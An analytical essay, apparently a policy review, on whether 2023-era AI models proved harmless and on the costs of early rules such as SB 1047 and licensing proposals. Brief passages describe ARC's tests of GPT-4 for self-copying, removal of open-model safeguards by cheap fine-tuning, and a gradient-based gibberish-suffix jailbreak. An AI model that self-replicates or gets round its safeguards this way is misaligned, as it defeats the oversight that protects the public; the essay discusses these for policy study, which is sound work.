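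The Center for AI Policy's exchange with its critics in 2023 is the best record of that difference. When the group announced itself on LessWrong, it said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Critics, including 1a3orn, objected in the thread. One searched Hugging Face for "Llama-2", found 3,276 models, and concluded that each would need government review and that officials could withdraw any of them at any time.

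A representative of the group answered point by point, describing the views as personal. The representative said the definition set which models the new authority would have legal power over, not which ones it would restrict. It was broad because nobody can predict a model's exact capabilities before training, and the representative accepted that it would cover some harmless models. The group then made or promised four changes. It dropped the token test, and it would exempt existing open models and add a fast track to exempt models that met the definition but were clearly not dangerous. Later versions would have tiers, and the lower ones would require reports but no licence.

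With those changes the proposal would not have banned Llama 2. Meta had already released the model, and without the token test its score of 68.9 percent put it just below the limit of 70. The representative said the group had deliberately placed the limit just above the best open model of the day, since anyone who wanted a weaker one could use Llama 2. This limit almost exactly fits Krishnan's complaint that the danger line is always a bit higher than today's models.

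The exemption protected only models that were already public, and the same representative wanted to stop open-source developers from going any further. The next open model to score 71 percent would have needed approval. So would many modified copies of Llama 2, since participants in the thread knew of dozens that scored above 70. Some of the harmless models that critics have in mind would therefore have depended on the fast track. In the thread, 1a3orn objected to setting the limit for government approval so low. He argued that an agency with thousands of applications would either scrutinise each one and become hated, or approve nearly everything and become a rubber stamp.

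The representative also conceded that probably none of the models then in existence could cause a catastrophe, and said that the group had deliberately set its limit well below the danger point. This affects how one reads step 1, because the group's proposal to license models at the level of Llama 2 did not rest on a belief that they were catastrophic. Their good record therefore does not contradict anything the group said about them. The group still has to show that the early limit was worth the burden it would have imposed.

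The critics also got the group to change its public description to say that only a few laboratories "and people working with their models" would be regulated. The representative explained that most AI development used small systems, such as image classifiers and weather models. One critic welcomed the correction but thought it still hid the scale of the effect, since people had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 weights more than 500,000 times. Both were right about the numbers, because the rules could exempt most AI developers and still cover many of the people who worked with language models.

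By April 2024 the Center for AI Policy had a complete bill to offer Congress. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) combined permits with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The bill set up a full licensing system, so what developers could do with a model depended heavily on how officials classified it.

### Cheaper computing and fixed limits

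Critics argue that even if a threshold missed every model of 2023, computing gets cheaper each year, so a limit that only the richest companies can reach today will catch ordinary models later. The history of 10²³ FLOP supports this argument. Only a few laboratories could afford that much computing in 2020, but by 2023 a threshold at that level would have covered a large share of open-weight models.

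Forecasts suggested that the same could happen at higher levels. CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, projected in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers could be training frontier models with about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4. That would be around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 200 times the American threshold and 2,000 times the European one. A model trained with just over 10²⁶ FLOP would by then be far behind the frontier but still covered, unless officials had raised the threshold.

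SB 1047's cost condition was an answer to this problem. Suppose that *T* is the compute threshold and *p* the market price of one operation. A newly trained model with training compute *C* was covered only if

C > T and C × p > $100 million,

which is the same as saying that C had to exceed whichever was larger, T or $100 million ÷ p. When a billion billion operations (10¹⁸) cost one dollar, the two conditions coincide at 10²⁶. If the price halves, a model needs more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations to be covered, and if the price falls to ten cents it needs more than 10²⁷. The limit in operations therefore rises by itself as computing gets cheaper. A model as large as GPT-4 could never have drifted into coverage because it had become cheap to train.

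From 2027 a state agency would have had to revise the compute threshold every year, with the approval of the bill's nine-member board. It would have had to consider how much compute had been used to train models identified as likely to cause critical harm, along with federal thresholds and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. If it did nothing, the original figures would have stayed in force. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. The blogger Zvi, who supported the bill, concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that the agency could in effect raise the limit but not lower it. That is true once 10²⁶ operations cost less than $100 million, as he expected they would by 2027. At a higher price, such as two dollars per 10¹⁸ operations, the agency could have lowered the limit, but only as far as 5 × 10²⁵.

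The cost condition only partly answers the rejoinder. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains that the price of compute has fallen, but developers' use of it has grown faster, so training the leading models has become much more expensive. Each year, more models would have cost over $100 million to train, and some would presumably have been harmless. But they would have come from companies that could spend $100 million on a single training run, not from the hobbyists and small laboratories critics usually mention.

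Fine-tuning raised a similar worry. To fine-tune a model is to train it further on additional data, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Opponents of an earlier draft feared that an unelected body could lower the limit for fine-tuning until small teams had to hire auditors. Legislators responded in August 2024 with a permanent minimum of $10 million. In the final text, a fine-tuned model became a new covered model only if

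- the model it started from was itself covered
- the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- those operations cost more than $10 million.

The developer who did the fine-tuning then took on the duties. Zvi reads the bill as leaving responsibility for anything smaller with the original developer, and that was plainly the intention. But the clause on smaller fine-tuned copies, or "derivatives", is oddly worded. It mentions those that use no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations but cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, it leaves out a copy fine-tuned for $50,000, which is the most common kind. A court might well have had to correct this. The gap doesn't affect the models of 2023, because neither Llama 2 nor Falcon 180B was a covered model, so none of their thousands of modified versions could be a covered derivative.

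The other rules had no such floor. Biden's order and the AI Act relied on officials to raise the threshold when it went out of date, which protects ordinary developers only if the officials do it. Some advocates intended to lower it instead. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually exempts more capable models. JOLT Digest (2026) presents this as a general objection to regulating by FLOP. In the CNAS projection, better algorithms would turn a thousandfold growth in compute into a millionfold growth in "effective" compute. If algorithms improve a thousandfold, a developer could match GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than any compute threshold in the table.

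A participant in the Center for AI Policy discussion made a simpler assumption. If efficiency doubles every year, 10²⁴ operations will achieve in ten years what takes 10²⁷ now. Anyone who thinks 10²⁷ is dangerous must then keep lowering the limit, and the participant suggested halving it each year. The participant expected such a rule to affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years, and considered that basically unavoidable. The critics' rejoinder is therefore strongest against proposals like this, which require the limit to fall towards ordinary models, and weakest against SB 1047, where the limit could mostly only rise.

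Regulators have kept using compute partly because they have nothing better. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, called the FLOP count "sort of the best thing we have" in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*. The Institute for Law & AI says officials can also verify it after training, but grants that it is "not infallible". The Center for Data Innovation criticizes the present definitions and wants a federal body to write one based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That definition would fit the risk more closely, but a developer could not always tell before training whether the rule applied.

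In SB 53, California kept the 10²⁶ threshold but replaced the test of training cost with one of company revenue. The law's heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a figure that legislators raised from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Whether a developer faces those duties therefore depends on its size, however much or little it spends on a training run.

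## What "proved harmless" means and what shows it

Hardly anyone disputes the critics' second step, that the 2023-generation models caused no catastrophic harm. When Walsh (2024) reviewed the evidence for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 2024, there were no reported cases of biological misuse involving AI. Nobody has since publicly traced mass casualties, or damage on the scale defined in SB 1047, to GPT-4, Llama 2 or any other model of their generation. But "harmless" can mean much more than "not catastrophic", and claims that the models were harmless in a broader sense need separate evidence.

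### Three meanings of "harmless"

Someone who calls the models of 2023 harmless may mean that they caused no catastrophe, that they caused no serious harm of any kind, or that they could not have caused a catastrophe however hard anyone had tried. Unlike the first claim, the last is about the models' capabilities rather than about events, so an uneventful record doesn't settle it, just as getting home without hitting anyone doesn't show that a drunk driver was fit to drive.

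The word "proved" is also ambiguous, since "the models proved harmless" can mean either that they turned out to be harmless or that somebody has demonstrated their safety.

The first five steps of the argument need only the claim about events. If no catastrophe was coming, a rule against catastrophes had none to prevent, whether the models were too weak, nobody dangerous tried to use them, or everyone was lucky. Step 6 needs more, because people can be right about a danger that never materialises. A critic who uses the models' record to show that the warnings were wrong also has to show that the danger was small, which depends largely on what the models could do.

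Critics often rely on this stronger claim. The business coalition against SB 1047 called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical", which was a judgement about what models could do. That judgement may well have been correct for the models of the time. Even the Center for AI Policy's representative, who wanted to license such models, thought probably none of them could cause a catastrophe.

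### Harm short of catastrophe

The claim that AI models of that period did no serious harm is false. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes "clear, demonstrated harm" from sexual deepfakes. Over the previous two years, people had used open-weight image generators to make vast numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. Older software could already do this, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images by 2020. The newer generators made it easier because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned models with people who had no technical skill. Many of these generators ran on a laptop or even a phone. Kapoor and colleagues also feared that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse would overwhelm the police.

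Chatbots have also been accused of harming vulnerable users. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of them. A court would have to decide how far the chatbot was to blame, but the alleged harm is serious.

None of this counts against step 2. Separate injuries to many individuals do not add up to a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it. The rules for frontier models would also have done little about most deepfakes, since an image generator that runs on a phone is much smaller than the models lawmakers had in mind. But because these harms occurred, critics who mean that the systems caused no catastrophe should say so instead of calling them harmless.

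### What a clean record can show

The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence that the models were safe, and statisticians have a standard way to work out how much. Drug companies have the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the drug could still cause it. Specialists therefore calculate the highest risk compatible with the trial.

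Suppose that every release of a frontier model has the same probability *p* of leading to a catastrophe, and that the releases are independent of one another. The probability that *n* releases all pass safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

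The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 20 as a round number for the leading models of the period, the approximation gives an upper limit of 15 percent, and the exact formula gives about 14 percent. Twenty safe releases therefore can't exclude a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from each model. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 299 safe releases, and lowering it to one in a thousand would take nearly 3,000.

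By the same formula, the record is weak evidence for telling a safe technology from a dangerous one. A 1 percent chance of mass casualties from each new product would be intolerable in almost any industry. Yet if each release had carried that risk, 20 in a row would still have passed safely 82 percent of the time. Someone who began by thinking a 1 percent risk and no risk equally likely should, after 20 safe releases, still give the 1 percent risk a probability of about 45 percent.

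Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because model releases are not independent trials. Developers trained their models in similar ways on overlapping text, and would-be attackers faced the same practical obstacles whichever model they used. If the difficulty of laboratory work stopped them, it did so for all 20 models, which makes the 20 releases closer to a single observation. Some models also had far more users than others, and the most capable ones presumably carried more risk, so a single value of *p* does not fit them all.

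The trials that matter for judging whether these models were harmless are serious attempts to kill large numbers of people, which are rare with or without AI. A critic could instead count every conversation that did not lead to disaster, rather than each release, as a trial. But almost all of the millions of people who used these models wanted help with an email or some code. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 involved a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. At that rate, one would expect one or two biological attacks in the two years after GPT-4's release, probably without any deaths. Even if the models had doubled the number of attempts, the most likely outcome would still have been no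 catastrophe.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how carefully anyone looked. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, point out that medical studies find more side effects when researchers actively search for them than when they wait for reports. Step 2 is well supported because a catastrophe is hard to miss, but a failed plot is much easier to miss. If someone ran Llama 2 on a private computer, got useful advice from it and then gave up in the laboratory, probably nobody else would know, and the public record would look the same as if the model had been useless.

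Direct tests of capability avoid much of this difficulty. Researchers can ask volunteers to attempt part of the task, give only some of them a model, and compare the results, without waiting for a rare attacker. They can learn more about what a model contributes from a few dozen such attempts than from years with no known attempts.

### What testers found

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, describes how the company had more than 50 specialists in fields such as chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity test the model before its release. They probed early versions, including one with minimal safeguards. Testers put questions about unconventional weapons to both GPT-4 and search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened their research, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. They thought the model would be most useful to people without scientific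 training.

The testers also found that many answers were too vague or impractical to use, and that longer answers contained more mistakes. The model could rework some known compounds, including harmful ones, but the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was "an insufficient condition for proliferation", because an attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment that are hard to obtain. In cybersecurity, the model could draft phishing emails and explain flaws in short pieces of code, but it performed poorly at building software to exploit those flaws.

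The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. In preliminary experiments, ARC found it ineffective at this. ARC had not fine-tuned the model for the task or tested the final version, and OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

The system card mostly reports what experts chosen by OpenAI found when they explored the model. RAND's study, published in January 2024, was a more formal experiment. Mouton and colleagues recruited 12 teams of three and asked each to play a group planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet plus one of two unnamed language models available in the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and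 each person could work up to 80 hours.

Four experts in biology and four in security then scored each written plan for feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9. Because an attack fails if either its biological or its operational half fails, the researchers combined the two scores using a geometric mean, which is low if either score is low. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the bottom of the range labelled satisfactory.

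The experiment was small, with twelve teams, and the published statistics imply that the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate benefit, although even a gain of 0.8 would have left the average plan at about 4.3. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had access to a model. An extra team skilled at getting round models' safeguards scored highest, at 5.24, but the researchers attributed its success to diligent reading of the scientific literature. That team also skipped the formal scoring discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

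Later that month OpenAI published a larger experiment with less reassuring results. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each participant worked alone for up to five hours on five tasks, one for each stage of making and releasing a biological agent. The biologists with access to GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one.

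Specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and by 0.25 among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 among the experts and by 0.41 among the students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. This correction is normal because a researcher who tests many outcomes will probably find a "significant" one by luck. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone. The company described the result as "at most a mild uplift" and warned that its sample was only large enough to detect very large effects.

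The correction drew public criticism, with good reason. Conventional significance tests are designed to prevent false alarms, but with a biological weapon, missing a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, as OpenAI acknowledged. Walsh adds that the scoring could hide useful help, since someone who missed an early step got no credit for later correct steps. He also thinks both organisations may have overstated their conclusions, because RAND tested only planning and OpenAI tested only access to information. Neither asked anyone to grow or release anything.

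A model that improves a written plan might still be no help in a laboratory, where OpenAI thought the main obstacles lay. A model might also help with laboratory problems that neither study included. The fairest reading is that the models of 2023 gave little help with planning a biological attack and, at most, modest help with finding information. This supports, but does not prove, the claim that they could not have caused a catastrophe. Mouton and colleagues noted that they had not measured how far those models were from being dangerous. The findings also don't apply to the models of 2025 and 2026, which need their own tests.

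### Marginal risk

Both experiments compared people who had a model with people who had the internet, and that comparison matters more than the content of a model's answers. A chatbot that recites facts about anthrax is less alarming if an encyclopedia contains the same facts. Kapoor and colleagues, two of whom proposed the normal-technology view, built a general method around this idea. It assesses marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what society already faces from older technology or other models. Uplift is narrower because it concerns what one person can do, while marginal risk also depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves.

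Their method, which they designed for open-weight models, has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

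Kapoor and his co-authors judged the marginal risk to be low when criminals use language models to search software for flaws. They knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open-weight model this way. Criminals already had automated tools for the task, and defenders can use the same models on their own systems, to which they have better access. For sexual deepfakes, Kapoor and his co-authors judged the marginal risk to be considerable, since the models made abuse much easier and good defences were hard to find. Even within one generation of technology, then, whether the models were harmless depends on the misuse and on the defences against it.

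Kapoor and colleagues then applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found that six were incomplete. The study of biological weapons, for example, established that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was available online. Critics of the early rules can fairly cite this finding against anyone who treated those studies as proof of danger, but it doesn't prove that the models were safe. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, and that their method leaves out risks nobody has thought of yet. They also set aside scenarios in which an AI system escapes control, which were among the harms that SB 1047 covered.

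The choice of baseline can also change the answer. A new model may add a noticeable risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with last year's open-weight model. If the same is true of each later model, the small additions could still add up to a large risk, so anyone who reports a low marginal risk should state the baseline.

SB 1047's exclusion for publicly available information was based on the same principle. The evidence from RAND and OpenAI suggests that much of what the 2023-generation models could offer an attacker would have fallen under that exclusion.

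### Safeguards and the case of Llama 2

Supporters of the rules can object that the models stayed harmless because their developers took precautions. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent the next seven months testing it and training it to refuse dangerous requests. The early version would suggest ways to kill many people with one dollar, and the released version refused. After the release, OpenAI monitored how customers used the model. If such precautions prevented a disaster, the clean record supports them and should not be used against rules that required them.

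The experiments lend this some support. One of RAND's two models refused so many questions that the teams using it went back to searching the internet. In OpenAI's trial, about a tenth of the students' conversations included a refusal, and some students spent a lot of time trying to get around the restrictions. The experts, who used a version without these restrictions, gained more from the model than the students did. This might be because their version was unrestricted or because they knew what to ask, but the trial's design makes it impossible to tell which.

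Some evidence also counts against the objection. RAND's other model was more forthcoming, and one team said its safeguards were easy to get around. Yet the teams with that model scored 0.56 points lower than those with only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. One of them was pleased with the model's help but produced the worst plan of the 12. The weaknesses that experts found in GPT-4 before release, such as vague instructions and factual errors, were limits of the model itself, not precautions OpenAI had added.

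Llama 2 is a cleaner test because users could remove its safeguards. Meta trained the model with safety in mind, and its licence prohibited a range of harmful uses. But as Kapoor and colleagues explain, anyone with the weights can fine-tune away a model's refusals and ignore the licence without the developer knowing. Llama 2's weights have been available since July 2023, and no known catastrophe has followed. Refusals and monitoring can't explain that, so the safeguards objection largely fails for models of Llama 2's ability.

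Meta, which had a commercial interest in open release, defended the practice in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration in March 2024, but said that it decided case by case whether to release a model openly. It had restricted Audiobox, a model that generates speech and other sound, to a small group of researchers because people might use it to impersonate others. The good record of the period's open-weight models may therefore partly reflect their developers' choices about which models to release.

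We can also learn little about stronger models from Llama 2. GPT-4 took far more compute to train, and the public has never had an unrestricted copy of it. Our knowledge of GPT-4 without its refusals comes from experts who tested early versions and from 25 biologists who used a special version for a few hours, under supervision, in a secure building.

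## What the rules would have cost and what they would have brought

The critics say that the early rules would have been costly (step 3) and would have brought no matching benefit (step 4). These claims are hard to judge separately because the same duty often produces both the cost and the benefit. For example, a legal duty to test a model for knowledge of weapons requires paying testers, but the tests also provide information about the model. If there was no catastrophe to prevent, as the record of the 2023-generation models suggests, a rule's other benefits would have had to outweigh its costs. Quite small benefits could justify a rule that costs a few million dollars a year, but only very large ones could justify keeping useful models off the market for months.

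Reporting rules impose the lightest burden, followed by duties to publish a safety plan and take reasonable care, then outside audits and shutdown duties, and finally licensing. Officials have estimated some of these costs, but the most alarming predictions came from businesses that opposed the rules.

### Reports to the government

The Commerce Department estimated the burden of Biden's reporting rule in hours. Its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed version of the rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or a very large computing cluster within the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects named in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to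 confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The bureau expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one full-time employee. At $500 an hour, a generous rate, the rule would have cost $2.5 million a year, or about $167,000 per company. That is about 0.17% of $100 million, the minimum training cost in SB 1047. The bureau wanted the rule adopted and gave no breakdown of its estimate of hours, so the estimate may have been too low. But even if the work had cost ten times as much, each company would have spent less than $2 million a year.

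Most of industry's complaints were similarly modest. In its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, called quarterly reports too burdensome and asked for one or two a year, along with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. The department could have granted both requests and kept the rule. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition against SB 1047, has written approvingly of Biden's order. It reported in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (February 2025) that many of its members had actively supported the order.

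The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that reporting requirements could weigh disproportionately on open-source projects, which don't fit ordinary ideas of ownership and possession. A company can easily say who holds the weights of a private model, but nobody can say who holds an open model's weights after thousands of strangers have downloaded them. This problem had not yet arisen in 2024, when the bureau wrote that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

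### Safety plans, audits and shutdown duties

SB 1047 would have cost developers more, because they would have had to write and follow a safety plan, pay for an annual audit and defend their decisions in court if something went wrong. The state and companies that rented out computing clusters would also have had new work.

An official estimate for SB 53, California's later law, gives some idea of what SB 1047 would have cost the state. Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) covers a July 2025 version of the bill, which still required annual audits from 2030. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and about $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff. Planning a public computing cluster, which had little to do with safety duties, would have cost another $2.5 million. SB 1047 would presumably have cost more, since it also created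 a board and required new regulations every year. Developers would have paid separately for lawyers, testers and auditors.

Opponents predicted much greater losses. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a consultants' study on a California Chamber of Commerce website, concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industry would close or leave. The consultants admitted that the loss was difficult to quantify and did not estimate how large those portions would be. Most of their figures describe the size of the industry at risk. The 111,259 jobs and $24 billion in wages are loose measures even of that, because they cover a category that includes most research in engineering and the physical and life sciences. The study also reports a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 percent instead of 132 percent.

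CalChamber itself later put the potential loss of future tax revenue "in the realm of tens of millions of dollars", which is hard to reconcile with the study. The consultants had estimated that employees in that one research category paid $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023. Even a loss of $90 million would be less than 5 percent of that, which does not suggest an exodus.

Encina Advisors expected companies to leave because the law was uncertain. The study quoted the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a prominent opponent of the bill, asking whether the $100 million included data, salaries or earlier training runs. This was a reasonable question about a draft, but the final text answered much of it by basing the figure on the average price of cloud computing.

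Supporters thought that many of the predicted burdens came from misreading the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, disputed the common complaint that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Even the earlier standard of "reasonable assurance" explicitly did not mean certainty, and courts have applied its replacement, reasonable care, for centuries. Brookings also argued that the bill did not cover start-ups and academics unless they spent enormous sums on computing, and that the new board could raise the thresholds if they became a problem.

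An earlier draft of the bill required developers to submit documents under penalty of perjury, and the start-up investor Y Combinator had promoted the idea that they could therefore go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Senator Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". In California, a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating something they know to be false. Legislators removed the criminal penalty anyway.

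Brookings also argued that reasonable care would have added little to developers' burdens, because they already owe it under tort law, which lets injured people sue. But if courts would have applied the same standard anyway, the duty of care would also have added little safety, which weakens the case for the bill. The bill's main additions were the written plan, the audit and the shutdown capability.

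A shutdown capability costs a developer little if it runs the model on its own computers. Developers could not have shut down copies on other people's machines, but the final text excluded those copies, though Brookings concedes that a June draft was unclear about them. The Chamber still objected to the separate duties for cloud companies, which would have had to collect customers' personal details and judge their intentions. It feared that customers would move to foreign providers. But in 2024 very few customers used enough computing power to trigger those checks.

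### The cost of waiting for approval

A licensing rule imposes paperwork on developers and may also make them wait for approval. A proposed California ballot measure comes close to such a rule. It would create a commission to certify frontier AI companies each year, and in limited circumstances the commission could delay an increase in a system's capabilities. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises legislators on budgets, estimated that the measure would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, at least ten times what the Department of Justice expected to spend on SB 53.

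The companies would pay most of this through fees, including an annual charge of up to 0.5 percent of their revenue from California. A company that earned $2 billion in the state could owe $10 million a year. The measure is much newer than the proposals of 2023 and also covers job losses, so its cost is only a rough guide to what they would have cost. The analysts wrote that companies might change their investment plans in response, with some effect on tax revenue, but that this was uncertain. They were thus more cautious in predicting the effects of a commission with power to delay new capabilities than Encina Advisors had been in predicting those of a bill without licensing.

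How much the public loses from a delay depends on how long the developer would have waited anyway. OpenAI had already held GPT-4 back for seven months of testing. If an agency had completed its review during those months, licensing might not have delayed the release. If the agency had begun a six-month review only when OpenAI was ready to release the model, the public would have lost half a year of use. The Future of Life Institute's proposed pause would have imposed a similar loss on every laboratory training a system more powerful than GPT-4. Nobody can add up these losses accurately, because they include all the work that people would have done with the models.

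Licensing could also have changed who controls AI. Jeremy Howard, a computer scientist who helped develop the training methods behind modern language models, argued this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He pointed out that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself away from the public and allow access only through a controlled service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. People inside the company would still have the full model and could fine-tune it, study its workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead over everyone else would grow.

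Howard thought that licensing would make this worse, because a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing model. He put the cost of training a powerful model at around $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford, but under licensing newcomers would also depend on officials whom the established companies had every reason to influence. He expected people shut out of the technology to try to steal the weights or take over the organisations that held them, and he feared that differences of power this large could end in violence and the destruction of society. He preferred to regulate risky uses and to make people disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure.

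This is a serious objection to licensing, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models of 2023 were harmless. Howard was describing what would happen if AI became extremely powerful. If GPT-4 was too weak to help anyone much with a catastrophe, it was also too weak to let a company with exclusive control of it dominate society. A critic can still count ordinary commercial harms, such as higher prices and fewer competitors, but the graver harm Howard feared would come only with models that might justify some regulation.

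### Open-weight models

Open-weight developers would have suffered most from any rule that held them responsible for later uses of a model. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) used Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model, to illustrate the problem. Its developers had trained it to repeat the Chinese government's positions, and it described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China. Someone else then fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version called Taiwan a sovereign state whose status was disputed.

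At the time, Senator Wiener was proposing to release the original developer from responsibility only if someone else's fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original computation. That threshold is more than 800 times the computation it took to reverse Qwen 2's politics. The developer would have remained responsible for almost every modified copy, including copies that behaved in ways it had tried to prevent. CalChamber gave a more alarming example, in which a stranger, perhaps years after a model's release, fine-tunes it on weapons data that the original developer had deliberately left out.

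Open-weight developers cannot recall a model once they have published it, so a duty of care is harder for them to satisfy than for companies that keep their weights private. Brookings defended the bill but accepted that a jury might find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model's weights without restriction. People had removed the safeguards from leading open-weight models in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. Brookings added that existing tort law might already lead to the same verdict. A cautious company might withhold a model on its lawyers' advice rather than risk such a verdict, and the public would then lose the model without an official ban or a court case.

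Howard proposed regulating deployment, meaning running a model in a system that people use, but not release, meaning handing over its weights and code. He argued that weights are only a list of numbers and cannot hurt anyone until somebody runs them. This approach works well for a hospital or a bank, because officials can inspect their systems, but a terrorist with a private computer will not register a deployment. If a released model is dangerous enough, a rule that applies only to its users will fail to stop those most likely to do serious harm.

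SB 1047 would have had none of these effects on the open-weight models of 2023, because it did not cover them. The advocacy groups' lower limits would have affected the thousands of modified versions of Llama 2 and the safety researchers who used them. A well-known experiment from 2023 shows why such researchers needed the weights. It produced an automatic way of writing strings of text, often gibberish, that make a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse. The method requires access to the weights because it calculates how each change to the text affects the model's output. The attack also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, even though their weights were private.

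Open weights had therefore helped outsiders find a weakness in closed products. Encina Advisors cited this attack as a reason developers might be unable to vouch for their models' safety. It is an equally good reason to let outsiders study weights. A licensing law could have exempted researchers or given them private access, but someone would then have had to decide who counted as a researcher.

### Whether limits on release escalate

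In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a limit on releasing models would grow broader over time because AI capabilities spread quickly. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months at most, so a government that stops companies from releasing a dangerous capability gains only that much time.

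If the government wants to keep the capability scarce for longer, it has to restrict open-weight models too, and then perhaps online access to the most capable closed ones. Enforcing this would require licences, and officials would decide which models companies could release. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether supporters would also restrict the movement of researchers between countries. They want anyone who proposes an extraordinary measure to say in advance where it would stop. They also expect the process to repeat with the next powerful technology, making emergency controls permanent.

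The history of such rules gives this argument only mixed support. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised putting any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The American government also abandoned its restrictions on encryption. California legislators at first loosened their early AI rules too, softening SB 1047 and then replacing it with a milder law.

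More recent events fit their prediction better, though not exactly. Governor Newsom began to revive parts of SB 1047 in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. But he was responding to cyberattacks by AI agents, not to people evading an earlier limit on release. At the federal level, Narayanan and Kapoor point to the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The administration has also made Anthropic suspend access to a model, even though the official scheme for examining new models is voluntary. So officials can move from light rules to heavy ones, but they can also impose heavy measures without any statute to build on.

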